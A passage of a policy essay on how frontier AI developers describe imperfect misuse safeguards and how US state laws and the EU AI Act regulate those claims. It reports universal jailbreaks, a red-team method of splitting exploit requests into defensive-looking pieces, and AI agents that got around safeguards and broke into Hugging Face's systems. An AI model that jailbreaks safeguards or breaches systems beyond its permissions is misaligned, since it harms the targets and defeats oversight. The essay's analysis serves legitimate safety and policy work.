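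By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in openly supporting a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Both did so before the legislature passed it in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The House vote was unanimous and the Senate vote nearly so (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, making it the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

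Illinois's SB 315 is good evidence against a simple version of the pre-emption theory. The leading companies had been publishing safety frameworks for years, and the state responded by making them compulsory, following similar laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act). The voluntary frameworks may have helped by showing legislators what they could reasonably ask for, as Wiener had argued in 2024. Companies that already had frameworks also had less to lose from such a law.

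The companies may still have preempted stricter rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. If a framework promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without saying how good the safeguards must be, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but can't easily conclude that the safeguards are too weak. Someone who hears that a developer passed an independent audit may not realize this.

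Even so, the audits were a real concession. Transformer reported that the original RAISE Act had also required them, but lost the requirement because of industry opposition. Two years after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI was promising to do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. Resisting regulation can also hurt the industry. When Illinois passed its bill, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* made this argument about the effort to block federal rules.

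### Pressure after a visible failure

Governments can also react strongly when a safeguard appears to fail. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) covers the federal suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which followed a single reported jailbreak. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added more safeguards.

In that case, pressure rose when officials learned of a weakness and fell when they saw a repair. That is how regulation should work if officials judge the repair correctly. But a jailbreak that nobody reports, or that a confidentiality agreement keeps secret, creates no pressure.

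State legislators also pushed harder in September. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the lawmakers behind the three state laws called on leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems, a different kind of failure from a customer's jailbreak. OpenAI was unveiling Astra at about the same time, and its assurance that the safeguards were sufficient didn't satisfy them. But the three lawmakers had spent years working on AI safety laws, so they were probably among the hardest legislators to reassure.

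The public doesn't seem complacent either. Transformer mentioned two polls in May 2026 that found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing of AI. But companies' assurances could still have had a large effect, for example by lowering support from 90% to 80%.

The public record probably makes pressure for regulation look more robust than it is. Journalists write about it when a safeguard fails and officials respond, but they have nothing to report when a legislative aide reads a system card, decides that the company has dealt with the problem and never drafts a bill.

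### A test for AI safeguards

An experiment could measure the effect of safeguard claims much more directly. Researchers could describe a model with dangerous cyber abilities to three randomly assigned groups. The first would read only about the danger. The second would also read the developer's statement that its safeguards are its strongest yet and sufficiently minimize the risk. The third would read both, plus outside testers' findings, including any universal jailbreaks, how long they took to find, and what else might stop an attacker.

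Everyone would then say whether they supported particular measures, such as mandatory testing or keeping the model off the market. Let $S_0$ be support among people who read only about the danger, $S_1$ support among those who also read the claim, and $S_2$ support among those who read the claim with its limits. The total effect of the claim is

$$S_0-S_1=(S_0-S_2)+(S_2-S_1).$$

The difference $S_0-S_2$ is the fall in support that remains when people know how good the safeguards are, and it may be reasonable. The difference $S_2-S_1$ is the fall due to false assurance. In the last carbon tax experiment, the corresponding figures were $S_0=70\%$, $S_1=60\%$ and $S_2=72\%$, so essentially the whole drop came from people overestimating the nudge.

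Such a study would need about 1,370 people in each group, or about 4,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%. About 160 per group would be enough to detect a fall of 15 points. Researchers should also ask people to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a representative, because ticking a box in favor of a law takes no effort.

Repeating the experiment with legislative staff would be worthwhile because they decide which problems reach legislators. They would be harder to recruit than the public, but Malhotra and colleagues managed to include government officials. In another version, participants could be told that every leading developer had adopted the safeguards, since voluntary programs reduced demand for regulation most when adoption was that broad.

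## What the law requires developers to disclose about remaining risk

If support for regulation depends on how well protected people think they are, lawmakers could help by requiring developers to publish how much risk remains with safeguards in place. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law on what developers must publish about catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to describe in some detail how they manage risk, but it doesn't clearly require them to state how much risk remains.

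### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with revenues of over $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since a more efficiently trained model could be just as capable and fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

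The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
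- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers biological misuse well but cyber misuse poorly. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked on cyber requests. If a criminal used one to get an exploit and then directed the attack personally, the attack could cause billions of dollars in damage without matching anything on the list. An attack that the model carried out unsupervised would be more likely to match. The law may therefore only partly cover a developer's statements about the kind of misuse that testers have most clearly shown to be possible.

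SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This covers a single well-known fact such as the formula for sarin. Other chatbots run on foundation models, so the exclusion doesn't let a developer dismiss a jailbreak on the grounds that they give the same answer, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. The developer could still argue that its model didn't "materially contribute" to the harm if an attacker could easily have used another model.

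### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. The law doesn't define adequacy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could probably comply by writing that a committee of its own employees decides what is adequate.

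Companies used to face only embarrassment for breaking a voluntary promise, but a developer must now comply with the framework it publishes. It can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might then learn of a lower standard only after a model has gone on sale under it.

The other main document is the transparency report, which is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

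SB 53 requires developers to summarize the "results" of assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model". This is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure of residual risk, a term it never uses. The phrase could mean the risk from the product customers get, including its safeguards, in which case a developer would have to give some account of the risk that remains. But a developer could also test the model without safeguards, report that it is dangerous, and list the filters it has added. That might satisfy the wording without telling readers how often the filters fail.

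In practice, what a developer must disclose about remaining risk depends on its own framework, because the law requires it to summarize the assessments that framework calls for. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both call for an estimate of the risk left after safeguards, though OpenAI publishes only a summary of the report that contains it. A developer whose framework never mentioned remaining risk would have much less to disclose, so a company takes on more legal obligations by promising more in its framework.

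SB 53 leaves two further gaps concerning jailbreaks. Developers must state the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, but that duty doesn't by itself require them to report what the evaluators found. The findings should appear, though, if the evaluators' work was part of an assessment under the developer's framework. The second gap is that the transparency report describes the model at release. If someone finds a universal jailbreak a month later, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to update the report. The developer also doesn't have to notify the state, because a jailbreak is not in itself a "critical safety incident". Misuse through a jailbreak would become one only if a catastrophic risk materialized and caused harm.

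The developer has 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests, as are employees' whistleblower reports and the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send the office, usually every three months. From January 2027, the public will get only annual reports with anonymized totals.

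### False statements, redactions and penalties

The provision of SB 53 most relevant to false assurance bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. It isn't limited to the required documents, so it should also apply to blog posts and interviews. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely believed a claim that no careful person would have believed isn't protected.

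Developers can redact information from the documents they publish if doing so protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements should deter a company from redacting an embarrassing result that has nothing to do with security, since investigators might later ask to see it.

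Only the state Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But several misleading statements might count as several violations, and the bad publicity could easily cost more than the fine. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

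An earlier version of SB 53 was tougher. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, and adding the good-faith exception. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This affects jailbreak reporting because many of the people who find jailbreaks are outside red-teamers working under confidentiality agreements. If one of them found a universal jailbreak and then read that the developer's safeguards had held, the law would not protect them for speaking up.

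Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that without audits, enforcement was "more 'trust' than 'verify'", and that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company. That seems right for a developer's claims about how well a classifier works, but too pessimistic for promises that outsiders can check against published documents.

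### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best example so far of what happens when someone tries to hold a developer to an unclear promise came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. The complaint wasn't about jailbreaks, because those safeguards guard against the model itself deceiving its developer or sabotaging research.

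According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model.

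Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty is publicly known. The office may have agreed with OpenAI or decided the case wasn't worth pursuing, or it may still be working on it.

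Under SB 53, good faith can excuse a misleading statement about compliance, but not a failure to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. If it decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading would not be a complete defense. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework's wording. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly said that the law basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

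The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether one condition or two had to hold before certain safeguards became necessary. That promise was fairly specific compared with "sufficiently minimize". If a dispute over it can go months without a public answer, an Attorney General would probably be reluctant to sue over a much vaguer promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law is close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk the same way, requires the same transparency report and includes the same good-faith exception. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which is a little more demanding than California's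 requirement to describe how it "approaches" them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

New York will also have a permanent office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules. This may eventually matter more than the differences in wording, because officials who read many frameworks could learn which phrases tend to obscure problems. The law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office, but its listed contents cover the company's ownership and contacts rather than safety.

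Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. This requirement and the state's framework requirement both begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification.

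The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

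The auditor has to determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the main section of the law. This mostly means checking whether the company followed its own framework, but the same section also bans misleading statements. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to compare the company's public claims about its safeguards with the unredacted evidence, which probably nobody else outside the company could do. State officials normally get only the redacted report, so the auditor may well know more than the regulator.

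California has since taken a softer approach to verification. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that, according to CIO Dive, set up a framework for outside assessment of AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. The California State Senate says the assessment framework is voluntary, so a developer with weak safeguards can choose not to take part.

### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring a statement of remaining risk, but the statement goes mainly to officials. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the models against attack, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce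 them with fines since August 2026.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer concluded that the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. A universal jailbreak is an obvious candidate for such a condition. Developers choose their own criteria, but they have to defend them to the AI Office, which can ask questions.

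The public may see little of this, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive material.

| Law | In force | What the public gets | What mainly officials get | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Framework and transparency report | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
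| New York | January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and the case that the risk is acceptable | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

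As of December 2026, the public gets more documents under the American laws, though a regulator gets better ones under the European rules. People can't rely on either to find out how much to trust a chatbot's safeguards.

### Whether the ban on misleading statements rewards silence

A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that penalties for misleading statements give companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since an executive is safest saying nothing about it in interviews. If so, the law could leave the public less informed, and a company that never mentioned the danger might seem less dangerous than one that discussed it openly.

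The objection has some force, because lawyers tend to advise clients to say less. But a large developer must publish its framework and summaries of its assessments, so it can't stay completely silent. The good-faith exception also protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. The fines alone seem too small to change what a company says, although a company might reasonably worry that an admission would be used against it in a private lawsuit.

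Suppose a developer knows that its classifiers stop most attacks and that a tester has found a universal jailbreak. Publishing only the first fact would be most likely to mislead, so the ban on misleading statements gives the developer a reason to publish both facts or neither. How often developers choose neither depends on how much they have to disclose, and SB 53 requires rather little about jailbreaks. The remedy for silence would therefore be to keep the ban and require more disclosure, such as whether any tester found a universal jailbreak.

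There's little sign so far that the law has silenced the leading companies. OpenAI disclosed AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress against Fable 5 in the model's launch post. Outsiders can't know what else the companies might have published without the law.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without triggering any duty to disclose under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. One likely reason the law didn't require disclosure is that it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only when death or bodily injury results. In the final rounds of amendments, legislators had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.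 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered it a mistake that the law didn't cover the breach, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In August, state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Consumer-protection laws could also apply to exaggerated claims about misuse safeguards, since they commonly ban deceptive marketing and don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophe.

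On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that it is unusual for a company to ask for more rules. The request was a smaller concession than it sounds, because OpenAI had just had the kind of incident it described and was already tightening its own monitoring.

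Calvin welcomed the substance of the changes, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. But he found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", because the company had backed the bill only after Newsom signed it. California's legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether there was time to pass the changes.

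The proposal would do little about false assurance from misuse safeguards because it concerns what models do on their own. A developer that learned of a universal jailbreak would still not have to tell anyone. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards, which could help if the standards covered how well safeguards must resist attack.

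### Federal access and audits

The federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 the same month, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore called the result a licensing system in practice.

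Early access could let officials check a developer's claims before customers rely on them, but the public benefits much less. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration would not release details, so people can't find out whether officials tested a model's safeguards or only its abilities.

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Hiring the auditors first makes sense if they help write the standards, but until February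 a company could truthfully advertise that it has an outside auditor, even though the auditor has had no agreed standard to apply. These auditors would be separate from the evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily given access.

### "Our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk"

A large developer that publishes this sentence in a system card when a tester has found a universal jailbreak may be breaking California's law, depending on the details.

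The statement has to be about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. That definition clearly covers a jailbreak that gets expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it may not cover one that helps a person carry out a cyberattack.

The statement must also be false or misleading. "Sufficiently" is so vague that the sentence is hard to prove false, but it is easier to show that it misleads. Most readers would probably take it to mean that no known method defeats the safeguards across a whole domain, and they would want to know if one did. If the developer describes the jailbreak in the same document and explains why it thinks the risk is still low, readers can judge for themselves. A disclosure dozens of pages away is better than none, but a court might reasonably ask how many people would find it.

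Finally, the developer can argue that it spoke in good faith and that its claim was reasonable. Whether that defense succeeds depends largely on what the developer knew at the time and what it had done about it.

| Situation | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The tester found a biological jailbreak before release, and the developer disclosed it and explained its reasoning | Probably lawful |
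| The same, but the developer didn't mention it and hadn't fixed it | The strongest case for a violation |
| The developer believed it had fixed the jailbreak, but nobody confirmed the fix | Uncertain, and better for the developer if it disclosed the missing check |
| The tester found a jailbreak that helps people direct cyberattacks | Possibly outside the law altogether |
| The tester found the jailbreak after release | Probably lawful when published, but risky to repeat |
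| The developer skipped a review that its framework requires | A violation of the framework, however good the safeguards are |

The third row resembles the case of GPT-5.5, where AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this, which would have helped it if anyone had complained. AISI's jailbreak might not have counted anyway, because it was for cyber requests.

New York's test will be the same from January. In Illinois, an auditor should eventually be able to read the tester's unredacted findings and decide whether the sentence was misleading. In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable despite the jailbreak. The sentence would be a poor explanation because it states the conclusion the developer is supposed to justify.

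## What an honest report on imperfect safeguards would contain

When a developer says "Our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk", most readers can't see the evidence for that conclusion, even though the decision to release a model can depend on it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Fable's strong safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". A developer can't show that its safeguards are perfect, but it can publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether those safeguards justify the release.

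### A checklist

Nine pieces of information would let an outsider judge most claims about safeguards:

1. *The threat.* Which attackers and harms should the safeguards stop, and which are outside their scope?
2. *The configuration.* Did testers attack the version that customers use, and does anyone have access without the safeguards?
3. *The testers.* How skilled were they, how many hours did they spend, and what could they see that an attacker can't?
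4. *Successes and failures.* Which attacks worked, as well as which didn't?
5. *Unresolved findings.* Which jailbreaks still work, and which fixes has nobody confirmed?
6. *Time to fix.* How long did the developer take to block each jailbreak after learning of it?
7. *Remaining risk.* How large is it, and how uncertain is the estimate?
8. *The comparison.* Is the risk low compared with withholding the model, with releasing it unguarded, or with what rival models already allow?
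9. *Grounds for reversal.* What finding would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model?

Readers can easily miss the first item even when a developer discloses it. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a footnote in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the new classifiers would at first cover only biological weapons.

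The second item matters because even a safeguard that works perfectly may not be running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon classifiers on traffic from contractors for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap covered about 50,000 people, and red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, therefore recommends that developers report on each major way of offering a model, instead of once per model.

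A developer can also choose the comparison that makes it look best. Safeguards that block 90% of misuse are excellent compared with an unguarded release, but withholding the model would have prevented the other 10% too.

### From jailbreak effort to estimated risk

A safety case combines these pieces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a British defense standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do anything dangerous. Once it can, the developer has to base the case on its safeguards instead.

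UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* divides this work into five steps. The developer specifies the attackers and harms it is guarding against, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and argues that they are sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the expected harm its model adds per year is below some threshold.

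First, experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the guarded model, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Banning the testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned an account and adds hours to their total. A second team works out how many hours to add by timing how long it takes to get new accounts past the identity checks.

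The developer then works out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose a novice sends $Q$ requests per month to an unguarded model, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ months. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The novice ends up with the same answers, and so the same chance of success $p$, but later:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

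The delay reduces harm because many people will give up first. If there are $a$ attempts a year, each success does harm $D$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected yearly harm is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world with the guarded model and for a world without it. The difference is the risk the model adds.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, each success kills 1,000 people, and the safeguards add two months of jailbreaking to every month of useful work. So someone who will spend three months gets only one month of help.

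| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 0.57% | 0.10% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 15 | 114 | 20 |

The unguarded model adds 99 expected deaths a year and the guarded one adds 5, so the safeguards remove about 95% of the added risk. The developer should have decided separately, when it set the threshold, whether 5 is acceptable.

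In Clymer and colleagues' plan, red-teamers keep attacking the model after release and searching the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading past the threshold. To check that a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use what they had learned.

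### The weakest inputs

The jailbreak effort is the best-supported number in this calculation, since testers can measure it, but the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose the safeguards add one month of jailbreaking per month of work instead of two, and the unguarded model gives a 0.3% chance of success after six weeks and 2.5% after six months. The guarded model then adds 25 deaths a year, five times as many as when the safeguards add two months per month of work.

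The other inputs are mostly expert judgement, because nobody has good data on how many people try to make biological weapons, how long they persist, or how often they would succeed. If there are 200 attempts a year, the guarded model in the example adds 50 deaths instead of 5. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the AI helps attackers only by saving them time. They suggest choosing pessimistic values, but warn that overdoing this would burden companies and amount to "crying wolf".

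Anthropic took the opposite view in its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, writing that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk were not yet feasible, and it made its case in words. That was honest about the uncertainty, but it makes it hard to identify what experts disagree about. With a rough model, two experts can see whether they differ about the number of attackers or the strength of the classifiers. But giving an estimate of "5 deaths a year" without a range would be worse than giving no number.

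The method also works poorly for cyber misuse, because a one-month grace period could be far too long for an attack that takes only days. Clymer and colleagues left such fast threats as an open problem.

### Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1

Two reports from September 2026 show how much developers already disclose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic does well to state which version it used for each test. It measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and resistance to cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5.1.

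Anthropic also reported the attacks that partly worked. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but Anthropic still described 11 possible breaks. In one, the model found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of these ended in a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

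Anthropic expects that weaker models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. This is the most important comparison, and it looks easy to test by giving the same testers the same tasks with only the weaker model. If they failed, Fable 5.1 would have provided real uplift, even though each of its answers was permissible.

Other parts of the card are weaker. Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours is compatible with a rate of one every 25 hours, and Anthropic gave hours for only one of its outside teams. It mainly concluded that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but critical is the top level of its draft scale, so this would still be true if it had found one of high severity. Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, the model that answers when the classifiers block a request, but this holds only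 while the classifiers work.

The robustness tests cover only cyber misuse, so they don't measure how well the biological safeguards resist attack. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The robustness section also doesn't estimate the remaining risk, say how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, or give any grounds for reversal. In 2025, Anthropic did better on the last two. It gave repair times and listed developments that would make it reassess the safeguards, such as signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than its bounty paid. If such a development could materially weaken its argument, an executive had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. However, Anthropic described the possible responses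 as illustrations, not commitments.

### OpenAI's report on Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra is more direct about remaining weaknesses and concedes that universal jailbreaks probably exist. OpenAI was also fairly specific about which attacks the safeguards had to prevent.

The summary at the front of the card is less useful. In it, OpenAI writes that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" and lists the kinds of testing behind this claim, but doesn't say how many outside testers there were, how many hours they spent, or how often they succeeded.

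The comparison with Sol is a bigger problem. In OpenAI's cyber tests, the share of jailbreak requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a nearly fivefold improvement. But Astra is much better at hacking. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than five times as much harm as one of Sol, the risk has gone up, other things being equal. The comparison shows that OpenAI's refusal training improved, but to decide whether to release Astra, OpenAI needed to compare releasing it with withholding it.

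Anthropic's report describes testers and failures better, and OpenAI's is more open about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. A report with both strengths would cover most of the checklist.

### An overclaim rewritten

Suppose an imaginary developer announces: "Our industry-leading safeguards ensure that Model X cannot be used to make biological weapons." With invented test results and the numbers from the worked example, an honest version might be:

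> Model X's safeguards should stop most people without specialist training from getting sustained help with biological weapons. They will not stop a government program, and they do not apply to 40 research institutions we have vetted. Twenty experienced testers spent 900 hours attacking the version now on sale, and two found universal jailbreaks, after 40 and 65 hours. We blocked both within six days. One tester has since found a variation that works on about a fifth of dangerous questions, and we have not fixed it. We estimate that releasing the model adds about 5 expected deaths a year compared with withholding it, and that without safeguards it would add about 99. The figure of 5 could easily be 0.5 or 50, mainly because nobody knows how many people will try. We will restrict access if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than two weeks.

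The honest version is much longer, and few newspapers would print it in full. A developer could shorten it to "The safeguards stop most people, but two of 20 expert testers got past them within 65 hours." That headline is less attractive than the original, but it would give a hospital or a legislator a much better idea of how far to rely on the safeguards.

The original claim would not have made the model any safer. The company would still have chosen to release a product it expected to kill people, and it would not have told anyone. Some readers will be appalled by that choice.

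### What candor costs

Some disclosures could help attackers. Anthropic withheld details of the biological threats it had prioritized in 2025, to avoid encouraging attempts. Reporting that safeguards are easiest to break on questions about one kind of pathogen would show attackers where to start. Reporting that testers needed 40 hours to break the safeguards is much less dangerous. It might encourage a few skilled people to keep trying, but it could also discourage everyone else.

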